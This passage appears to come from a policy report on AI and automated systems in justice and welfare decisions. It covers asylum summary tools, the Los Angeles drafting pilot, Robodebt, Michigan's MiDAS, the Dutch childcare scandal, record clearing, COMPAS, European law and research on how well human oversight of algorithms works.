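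Users had about 135,000 conversations with JudgeGPT by May 2026, so a fifth would mean that perhaps 25,000 of them included such a request. Some judges may have asked only to test their own view, and the logs do not show whether they adopted the answer. Targeted training made judges more likely to decide first and then ask JudgeGPT to write up the decision.

Use has since fallen from 692 people in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of 1,531 with accounts. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* points out that newer models write better and make up less than GPT-4. Some judges may have switched to those models. If so, researchers can no longer see what these judges ask.

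### How an error reaches a signed decision

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, piloted two AI tools in 2024. One summarises interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages, and the other answers caseworkers' questions about claimants' home countries from policy documents. Both use GPT-4o and write new text rather than just retrieving passages, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026).

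The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that caseworkers who used AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. Those who used an AI search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Caseworkers logged these times themselves. In a sample of decisions, quality checkers upheld a similar share whether or not caseworkers had used each tool.

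The quality result for the summary tool is seriously limited because specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. In a full rollout, the Home Office would have to keep paying for this screening, which the 23-minute figure does not include, or let through about 90 faulty summaries in every 1,000 claims. The screening may also have missed some errors. Byline Times (2025) cites a report by the news service Context in which half of the caseworkers in the pilot said the tool had got things wrong.

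In a hypothetical case, a claimant says in her interview that the police came to her house in March, and again in May, when they took her brother. The summary leaves out the second visit, so her caseworker takes the March visit to be the whole claim and searches the transcript for details of it. That search might have exposed an invented event, but the caseworker has no reason to look for an event the summary omits. The pilot's summaries also gave no references to the transcript, so a full check meant rereading it. The caseworker refuses the claim because a single visit does not show a continuing danger. A human has signed the decision, and it follows logically from the facts in the summary, but those facts are incomplete. The claimant may never learn that a summary was involved.

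The government responds that a human remains in charge. In *Asylum*, a minister's written reply to a parliamentary question, Norris (2026) stresses that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. Caseworkers interviewed after the pilot said the summaries had not influenced their decisions. But there were only 11 interviews, and a summary that tells people what a claim is about could influence them without their noticing. The immigration law site EIN reports a legal opinion that the tools may breach duties of procedural fairness and equality.

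The pilot was too small to show whether the summary tool treats some groups worse. The Home Office compared outcomes for the most common nationality and found no significant difference, but it had too few cases to test every other characteristic. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that it is also unknown how the faulty 9% of summaries were spread across nationalities and languages. If 9% of summaries were faulty for one language and 14% for another, evaluators would need roughly 630 summaries in each language to have a good chance of detecting the difference, but caseworkers in the test group logged only 334 cases in total.

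### The Los Angeles pilot

A draft ruling can mislead a judge in the same way. In Los Angeles, about six civil judges have access to Learned Hand, an AI tool that condenses hundreds of pages of filings and drafts tentative rulings using samples of the judge's writing. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* reports that the pilot costs just over $300,000 and should run into early 2027. Judges must review and edit every draft. The tool also checks each sentence against the sources it cites, which could catch an invented case but not necessarily an argument the draft omits.

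Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, worries that judges who read a draft before forming their own view will be drawn towards it. He thinks drafts by human clerks have the same effect. Deciding before reading the draft, as the Shenzhen judges do, reduces this risk.

Parties may not find out that a judge used the tool. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that the court's policy requires disclosure only when AI has written the entire document. Since judges have to edit every draft, that rule may never apply. The court would not say whether litigants know about the pilot. It says it tests the tool on motions judges have already decided, but the contract allows its use in live cases. The court's chief executive also says judges mainly use the tool for research, summaries and help with tentative rulings. By contrast, Sargeant notes that a British tax judge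 confirmed in a published decision in September 2025 that Microsoft's Copilot had summarised the parties' documents.

A litigant who knows that a judge relied on an AI summary can ask whether it included her best argument. She has reason to ask, since the US Senate has investigated federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey over AI-drafted decisions with serious factual errors. The Los Angeles contract would also allow the tool in some criminal matters, including challenges to convictions. The court has not explained in detail how it will decide whether that is safe, and Learned Hand has not published the results of its tests for bias and accuracy.

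### Does a shorter queue help the weaker side?

Whether a faster decision helps someone depends on what they have while the case is pending. A worker chasing wages or a defendant in jail gains from an earlier decision, provided it is right. A tenant facing eviction keeps her home until the court rules, so a faster ruling may mean she loses it sooner. In asylum cases, faster decisions would bring safety sooner to people with strong claims but would also make those with weak claims leave sooner. UK asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in April 2025, and EIN reports that a plan to speed them up was also meant to cut accommodation costs and accelerate deportations.

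Losing a case sooner can be fair. The landlord may depend on the rent, and a slow court does not give a tenant without a defence a right to stay. But speed is unfair when it makes people lose cases they should have won. Suppose 100 tenants face eviction, and 30 have a good defence but need up to four weeks to get advice and find their documents. If the court hears the cases after eight weeks, all 30 can be ready. If AI lets it hear them after two weeks and only 10 are ready, the other 20 may lose homes they were entitled to keep. Hearing the cases after five weeks would still save time, and all 30 could be ready.

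Courts could therefore use AI to cut the time papers wait for a judge, while protecting the time people need to prepare. Neither the Pakistan trial nor the Home Office pilots tested whether faster work had this effect on weaker parties.

Records of individual cases could settle much of the question. A court would need to record when each case began and ended, who won, whether each side had a lawyer and whether an appeal succeeded. In Pakistan, researchers could link such records to the judges in the three groups and compare the groups from 2025 onwards. If the extra cases were mostly quick rulings against people who had no lawyer or never appeared, the faster pace would have hurt weaker parties. If those people won as often as before and higher courts reversed no more decisions, the shorter wait would be a real improvement. For asylum claims, the Home Office could publish the share of faulty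 summaries by language and nationality, and compare how often appeals succeed in cases where the caseworker used a summary and cases where they did not.

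## When the machine decides alone: welfare debts and cleared criminal records

In the Home Office pilots, a caseworker still had to sign each asylum decision. Some welfare agencies have gone further and let software decide that people owe money or have committed fraud, with disastrous results in Australia and Michigan. But several American states use software to clear old criminal records, including those of many people who never applied under the earlier system.

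### How Robodebt created debts

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, nicknamed Robodebt, to look for people it had paid too much in benefits. The system compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink, with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the employers' figures often covered a whole year, so the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

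Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings. The system averages their A$26,000 income for the year to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates that Centrelink overpaid them by A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The person owes nothing, but the system bills them A$5,850 plus a 10% penalty of A$585.

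The benefit rates in this example are invented, but the work pattern was real. Deanna Amato, who brought a test case against the scheme, had worked full-time for half the financial year and then claimed a student benefit for the other half. Steady earnings were unusual among people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the later inquiry, used government data in an Austaxpolicy article to show that fewer than 3% of people on youth payments who had any income had a stable income over the year. For the main unemployment benefit, the figure was about 5%.

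### Proving a debt wrong

Before Robodebt, Centrelink used data matching to pick out about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies. An officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. By late 2016 Robodebt was sending 20,000 notices a week. The overview from the Royal Commission into the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the work of checking moved from the agency to the recipient.

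People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. Many letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact.

If a person did not reply, the system averaged their income and raised a debt. It could do the same to people who replied honestly. The website asked them to confirm their employer and total earnings, and some did because the figures were correct for the year. Nobody warned them that the system would spread those earnings over fortnights when they had not worked. By late January 2017, the system had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed. The debt notices did not explain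 the calculation.

### Who was at fault in Australia

The legal rule was sensible, because a person with no earnings this fortnight needs help this fortnight. The code had faults, such as sometimes deleting income that people had already declared, or counting the same job twice because the employer's name appeared in two forms. But most of the damage came from averaging, which worked as officials had designed it.

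Those officials had good reason to know that averaging was unlawful. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that it might be. The next year's proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. A tribunal later cancelled some of the debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department recalculated those people's debts but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. The department stopped in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, rejected the method.

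A court and two inquiries disagreed about how much the officials knew. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge found little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission, which obtained more than 958,000 documents, found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) then examined six people. It found that one official had intentionally misled another department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal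 trial.

### What Robodebt cost

According to the Federal Court of Australia, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to cancel the debts and refund the money. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, including legal costs.

After an appeal, the parties agreed to a further A$475 million in compensation, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people can choose a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment. Payments after individual assessment should begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. No payment will be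 adequate for some people. In 2021 the judge heard from a mother whose son killed himself after receiving a demand for money that she says he did not owe.

The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to include the A$1.76 billion in cancelled and refunded debts, which nobody had owed. Even so, the scheme was a financial failure. The budget package that introduced it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

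Besides the Robodebt debts, Centrelink unlawfully calculated another set totalling A$4.31 billion and affecting almost three million people, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025). Welfare debts unrelated to Robodebt therefore cannot be assumed to be accurate.

### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan made a similar error and also accused claimants of fraud. Its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the 2008 recession. In October 2013 the agency started using software called MiDAS to find fraud, decide cases and collect penalties. A contractor recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to call claimants fraudulent, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020).

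The software looked for people who had received both wages and benefits in the same three months. If the employer had not listed weekly earnings, the software divided the total wages equally among the 13 weeks. A worker who earned $5,200 in four weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $400 in each of the nine weeks on benefits.

MiDAS then sent claimants a questionnaire that asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. If claimants ticked "I needed the money" as their reason, MiDAS found that they had committed fraud, even if they had denied giving false information. It made the same finding if they did not answer within 10 or 14 days. Many of those who did not answer never saw the questionnaire, because the agency sent it to old addresses, or posted it to an online account and sent an email that did not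 mention fraud.

The agency could then demand a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, as well as the overpayment itself. Patti Jo Cahoo received a notice to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. If people did not pay, the system could have their tax refunds intercepted, and the agency could take part of their wages. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that some people lost their homes or went bankrupt.

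### What the 93% error rate means

The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from the first official review, as reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The official review covered only about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had not appealed.

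| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these figures mean that the agency reversed about 70% of the findings. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Finding fraud in those cases was still a serious error, because the law required intent and the penalty could be four times the debt.

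The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that human involvement helped, but investigators may also have received the stronger cases. Their involvement was often slight. Staff who decided cases could use the same sequence of yes-or-no rules as the software, so they could repeat its mistakes. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published by the Michigan agency partway through the review of cases with staff involvement, attributed 72% of reversals to the use of averaged wages.

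The law, the code and officials' decisions all contributed to the errors in Michigan. The legislature had set the harsh penalty, and the agency could not lower it without a change in the law. The code could not determine intent, but officials let it make findings of intent and treat silence as proof. The state stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later required a human to verify each finding.

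Compensation reached far fewer people than the false accusations did. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a separate $20 million settlement. Carr says it covered about 3,000 people, although the system had wrongly accused about 40,000. In another case, Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) reports that a federal appeals court ruled for agency supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures broke clearly established law.

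### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who received a childcare allowance as fraudsters, mostly in the 2010s. Software chose whom to investigate, and officials made the accusations. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk model, used from 2013, that learned from past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors. It gave applicants a higher risk score if they were not Dutch citizens. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores, without any explanation of why the model had selected them.

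The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A parent's nationality was not evidence that a form was wrong, but using it made foreign parents more likely to be investigated. The extra investigations could also skew the data for later versions of the model, much as heavier policing skews arrest records.

The legal rule turned small mistakes into large debts. A parent who received €10,000 for childcare but could not prove that she had paid €300 of her own share could have to repay all €10,000. This was the authority's strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Removing nationality from the model would have spread these demands more evenly but left them just as harsh. Officials also ignored parents' evidence and refused many of them payment plans. The government resigned over the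 scandal in January 2021.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam later tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model that would select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* disclosed the details in June 2025. The model used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and previous benefit claims, but not nationality, gender or age. The city also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

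Early tests showed that the model wrongly selected applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more and others for less when the model learned. This greatly reduced the bias in tests on past cases. But in a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly selected Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, so the city abandoned it.

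A correction that works on old cases can fail on new ones because the applicants are different, and correcting for nationality does not correct for gender. Developers also have to choose among fairness measures that can conflict. Supporters of automation can reasonably say that the pilot worked, since Amsterdam measured the problem within months and had agreed in advance that it might stop the project. Michigan, by contrast, ran its system for almost two years before turning off automatic fraud decisions. Critics can reply that Amsterdam took great care and still did not get a fair model.

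### Clearing criminal records automatically

Michigan also provides the best evidence for the opposite use of automation, clearing criminal records. Many American states let people clear old convictions, which can otherwise keep them from getting a job or renting a home. Traditionally a person had to apply to a court, which could mean finding old records, giving fingerprints, paying fees and attending a hearing. In *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020), J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found that only 6.5% of eligible people in Michigan cleared a record within five years of becoming eligible.

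"Clean Slate" laws instead require the state to find eligible records and clear them. Pennsylvania passed the first in 2018. In about its first year, the state's system sealed more than 30 million cases, many of which had never led to a conviction. Michigan's system started in April 2023. State officials said it immediately cleared at least one conviction for more than a million people and left about 400,000 of them with no convictions on their records.

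The benefit to each person is less certain. Prescott and Starr found that wages rose by more than 22% within a year of clearing a record, but the people they studied had applied for clearance, perhaps because they were already looking for better work. Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, found that removing an existing record did not improve employment on average. It did increase work through gig platforms, which often check records but do not hold interviews. An old conviction may already have kept someone from gaining years of work experience, which clearing the record does not restore.

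Automatic record clearing can remove racial gaps in who manages to apply, but not gaps in who qualifies. *Racial equity in eligibility for a clean slate under automatic criminal record relief laws* (Mooney, Skog and Lerman, 2022) found in California records that about one in five people with convictions qualified to have all of them cleared, and that the share was lower for Black people than for white people. It estimated that two changes to the eligibility rules would cut the share of Black men with a conviction on record from 22% to 9%, and narrow the gap with white men from 15 percentage points to 7. These estimates simulate who would qualify and do not measure what happened after a law took effect.

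The software also misses people whose records are incomplete. If a court never recorded how a case ended, or two databases spell a name differently, the program may fail to identify someone who qualifies. Debt can exclude people too. Pennsylvania's original law required people to pay all their court fines and fees first, which kept out many who could not afford to. The state dropped that condition in 2020, but people must still pay any compensation they owe to victims.

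### Who bears the mistakes

In all these systems, most people do nothing, so the outcome depends on what the software does by default. Suppose Centrelink writes to 1,000 people and 400 make contact, the same share as in the pilots. For the other 600, Robodebt treats each person's average earnings as their actual earnings. Now suppose 1,000 people qualify to clear a record. At the rate Prescott and Starr found, about 65 would clear it by applying. An automatic program that missed one eligible person in ten would clear 900.

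The 100 people the program misses are no worse off than before, as long as they can still apply to a court. A person with a false debt loses money unless they find the error and prove it. Mistakes in people's favour can also cause harm, since a nursing home might hire someone whose record the state should not have sealed. But the state can look for such mistakes itself, without making a million people prove they deserve a clean record.

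Any program that can refuse help can do the same kind of harm as one that imposes a debt, even if it is meant to deliver benefits. Colorado's benefits software, for example, denied health insurance to cancer patients.

It matters more whether the records contain the fact the law depends on. A date of conviction and the name of an offence are usually enough to apply a simple record-clearing rule. But annual pay does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and an unanswered questionnaire does not show an intention to deceive. Agencies could still use such data to decide which cases to investigate, as Centrelink did before Robodebt, but a person would have to find the missing fact before demanding money.

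A program that applies the law correctly can still be unjust, because the law itself may be harsh, as the Dutch repayment rule was. Outsiders can check whether a program follows the law if they can read its rules. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make these rules available to independent experts. A welfare lawyer who saw that the Robodebt system divided a year's pay by 26 could have recognised the problem without understanding the software.

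## Reasons, appeals and human review: is the hearing still fair?

An expert who reads a program's rules may find a mistake that affects thousands of people, while the person whose case is being decided may find a different kind, because she knows facts about her own life that the records lack. To use that knowledge, she needs to know why the decision went against her and to reach someone who can change it. Courts have disagreed about how much of this the law guarantees, and many agencies rely on a human reviewer to provide it.

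### A secret score at sentencing

In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A COMPAS report rated him high-risk, and the judge mentioned it when refusing probation and sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this denied him due process, partly because the formula was a trade secret, so neither he nor the judge could see how it had turned his answers into a score.

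The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It found that the score had not determined the sentence, because the judge had given independent reasons for it (opinion reproduced in California Courts, 2024). *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (Wisconsin State Public Defender, 2016) quotes the limits the court set. A score may not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must explain what else supports the sentence, and the report must carry a written warning about the score's weaknesses, including its secret formula.

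The court gave weight to Loomis's ability to check the answers and records that went into the score. He could catch some mistakes that way, such as a report that listed four past arrests when he had only two. But suppose the formula counted one arrest twice, once as an arrest and once as a sign of "criminal associates". Every input would be correct but the total would be too high, and nobody in the courtroom could find out.

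Judges can also meet the duty to give independent reasons without changing much about how they use the score. Suppose a judge is considering four years, sees a high score and settles on six. The defendant's record and the seriousness of the crime will usually support six years as well as four, so an appeal court that reads the judge's reasons cannot tell whether the judge added two years because of the score.

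### Unexplained formulas in Houston and Arkansas

Teachers in Houston did better with a similar complaint. Their school district scored them with EVAAS, a statistical method that predicts students' progress from their earlier test results and compares the prediction with their actual results. A teacher with a low score could lose a bonus or a job. The formula was a trade secret that even the district could not see, according to the opinion in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017).

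EVAAS calculated teachers' scores together, so correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's. The district had told teachers that this was why it would not promptly fix mistakes.

The judge rejected the argument that the scores were irrational but let the claim about unfair procedure go ahead. Teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores (quoted in Ravitch, 2017, *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*). The judge didn't order the company to reveal its formula, and suggested that the proper remedy was to stop using secret scores for such decisions. The district settled before a final judgment and, according to the teachers' union AFT, agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge.

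Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas assessed disabled people and used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care each person received. The state then began feeding the assessments into software that set the hours by formula, and many people lost care although their health had not improved. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The state sent people letters that gave the new number of hours but did not properly explain it, and a federal court found the letters inadequate.

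The litigation showed that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, but a state court blocked the formula because the agency had not properly told the public about it before adopting it. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in 2017. The successful objection was the one Citron raised about programmers making law.

American courts seem more willing to tolerate a secret formula if a human adds their own reasons, which helps reconcile the three cases. Loomis's judge had given reasons apart from the score, whereas in Houston a low score could itself be the reason for dismissal, and in Arkansas the software set the hours. Much therefore depends on whether the human has really considered the case.

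### What counts as a decision in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. In a case decided in December 2023, a German bank had refused a woman a loan because of a low score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

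The EU Court of Justice disagreed. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision to the applicant, and the bank couldn't have explained the score because it didn't know how it worked.

A welfare office that refuses nearly every claim a program marks as suspicious would be in much the same position as the bank. It is harder to tell whether a judge draws strongly on a score. How often the judge's decisions match the score is a poor guide, since Dane County's commissioners usually made the recommended decision even when they hadn't seen the recommendation. A separate EU law, not the GDPR, governs criminal courts' handling of prosecutions.

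In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice considered what a person can ask to know about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court said she was entitled to a clear and concise account of how the system had used her data to reach its result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not, because few people could understand it. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

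A statement of this kind, called a counterfactual explanation, could have helped people in Arkansas. Suppose a woman's letter said that she would have kept her 56 hours if her file had recorded that she cannot get out of bed without help. If that is true, she would know which fact to correct. But the letter would help her find only mistakes in the facts the software used, not mistakes in how the software handled her illness.

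### The EU AI Act and the UK's new rules

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as "high-risk" if courts use it to help research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. The same category covers similar uses in arbitration, but not office tasks such as removing names from judgments. Suppliers must test the accuracy of these systems, keep records of how they operate and design them so that a person can understand and reject their output. The court must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act also gives people who are seriously affected by a decision a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements.

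The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes courts. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for systems already in use before the duties apply. In the meantime, courts remain bound by the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. *Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* argues that AI judging could undermine this right.

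Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the GDPR, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, an organisation that wanted a machine alone to make a significant decision about someone generally needed that person's consent, a contract or specific legal authority. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed that general restriction in February 2026, but kept a stricter rule for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. An organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the person about it, let them respond and contest the result, and have a human review it if they ask.

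These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. An agency whose staff only glance at each result therefore has a reason to call their involvement meaningful. If a court agreed, people would lose their right under these rules to have the decision reviewed.

### The case against relying on human review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who ran the laboratory experiments with Chen on how people use risk scores, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that most of them give people a task they cannot do, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They tend either to defer to it or to override it in ways that introduce new errors.

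Green argues that such policies can be worse than useless, because they make it easier to adopt a bad system. An agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on a junior official instead of the people who bought or built the software. Green would require agencies to show in advance that using an algorithm is appropriate and that their form of oversight works, and then to seek public approval.

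Reviewers do sometimes catch mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had given them some incorrect risk scores, and they were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. But these staff had other information about the family, including the caller's account. Green's argument is therefore strongest where the reviewer sees little besides the machine's output.

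### What a reviewer needs

More time would help human reviewers catch wrong automated refusals, but so would giving claimants reasons that help them spot mistakes. Suppose a caseworker has to review 70 refusals in a seven-hour day, and seven of them are wrong. She has six minutes for each. If it takes 25 minutes to read a file properly, she can read only 16, and if she picks them at random, she will probably reach one or two of the wrong refusals. If the agency gives reasons with each refusal, and 20 people write back to dispute theirs, including five of the seven who were wrongly refused, she can pick her 16 files from those 20 and expect to reach four of the wrong refusals.

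The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the software, such as the full transcript behind a summary. Her review will add little if she has to follow the software's rules, as some staff in Michigan did.

Reviewers have authority only if they can change the result. If a caseworker needs a manager's signature to override the program but not to approve its refusals, she will approve some refusals she doubts. Deferring to the program can also make a decision unlawful. Zerilli et al. warn in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that officials who blindly trust a machine may be improperly handing over discretion that the law gave them.

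Last, reviewers need a reason to disagree with the software. If the caseworker accepts a bad recommendation, she can blame the software, but if she overrides a good one, the mistake is hers. Agencies could change this by checking a sample of the refusals she approved as well as those she reversed. They could also warn reviewers about a tool's known faults. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people recruited online made mock parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an explanation of how fair the model was. The explanations made their decisions fairer. However, half of the models that came with explanations appeared highly biased, and few agencies would tell their staff that newly bought software was highly biased.

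British policy treats human oversight as the main safeguard for AI in the justice system, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice policy brief* (2026). Yet Sargeant found no evaluation of a British system that examined whether the oversight works. An agency could easily test this by adding 50 recommendations it knows to be wrong to a caseworker's ordinary work, counting how many she catches, and correcting the rest before anyone receives a decision. The agency could defend relying on her review if she caught 45 of them, but not if she caught five.

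### Does a human in the room make it feel fair?

Human review seems to reassure the public whether or not the review is any good. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human, but adding a human reviewer closed the gap, even if the reviewer gave the case only minimal scrutiny. In a smaller experiment with 264 people, reported in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) also found that people viewed human decisions made with AI much like decisions made by humans alone.

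Chen and colleagues call the resulting danger "human-washing", meaning that a token human could make a flawed process look legitimate. This supports part of Green's argument, and a token reviewer could also leave more people wrongly refused. Suppose an agency's program refuses 100 people what they are owed, 40% of them appeal, and every appeal succeeds. That leaves 60 people wrongly refused. Now suppose a hasty reviewer corrects 10 of the 100 mistakes, but only 30% of the other 90 people appeal, because more of them trust a result that a person has signed. Their appeals correct 27 mistakes and leave 63, three more than without the reviewer.

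The reassurance was complete among White participants and among conservatives, but only partial among Black liberals. In *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a talk on the same research, Hermstrüwer (2026) reported that Black participants rated courts that combined human and machine as less fair than White participants did. One plausible reason is that a human judge reassures only people who trust human judges.

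### Why the surveys disagree

In Britain, much more modest uses of AI put people off. Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), whose work Sargeant describes, ran two experiments with representative samples about a tribunal that hears benefit appeals. In one, some of the 1,186 participants read that AI had summarised the papers for the judge. In the other, some of the 1,242 participants read that AI had recorded and summarised the hearing.

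| Share who agreed | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI summarises the papers** | | |
| The process ensured fairness | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| The judge could make an informed decision (strongly agreed) | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| **AI summarises the hearing** | | |
| The process ensured fairness | 23.3% | 14.5% |
| The judge could make an informed decision | 30.4% | 19.0% |

Without AI, 57.9% of one experiment's representative sample thought the process fair, compared with only 23.3% of the other's. This gap is hard to explain, so the figures may count different answers, such as "agree" in one case and "strongly agree" in the other. It is safer to compare results within each experiment. In both, AI made the process seem less fair, although a human judge still decided the appeal.

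In a Kenyan survey of 2,246 people, participants rated court decisions about as legitimate when a computer program did the legal research as when a human did. Flanagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots*, gave participants cases to judge. In one, Martin rides a motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall to stop a violent attack and is charged under a rule that bans such taxis there. The court's decision had an average legitimacy rating of 3.51 out of 5 when it relied on a human researcher and 3.49 when it relied on "a special computer program". How the court applied the rule made more difference, with an average of 3.59 when it followed the rule's purpose and 3.40 when it followed the wording.

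Kenyans may be more open to AI because their courts have a backlog of about 500,000 cases. But the two programs also did different jobs. Kenya's researched the law, while Britain's read the appellant's papers for the judge. Many British respondents saw this as a shortcut and a threat to careful human attention. People may more readily accept a program that helps a judge find the law than one that reads their evidence for the judge.

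How a judge uses AI probably matters too. According to Whittaker in *AI use in the courts*, the British tax judge who disclosed an AI summary thought the case suitable for one because it involved a narrow question of case management that the tribunal could decide on the papers. No one has surveyed the parties in that case, and the British and Kenyan results both come from people reading about imaginary disputes.

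In the American study *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) gave 1,800 people a story about a judge who relied on expertise, an AI tool or both. Average ratings for fair procedure were 3.44 out of 5 for expertise alone, 3.35 for both and 3.21 for AI alone. The gaps are small partly because three of the four questions behind each rating asked about judges in general, not the one in the story.

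Black participants gave higher fairness ratings on average (3.39) than White (3.32) and Hispanic (3.30) participants, but those averages include ratings of the judge who used no AI. They therefore don't establish the claim in the paper's summary that Black participants saw AI-assisted decisions as fairer than the other two groups did. The test of whether AI affected the groups' ratings differently was not statistically significant. The evidence is firmer that Black participants' trust in AI depended more on whether they thought judges trusted it.

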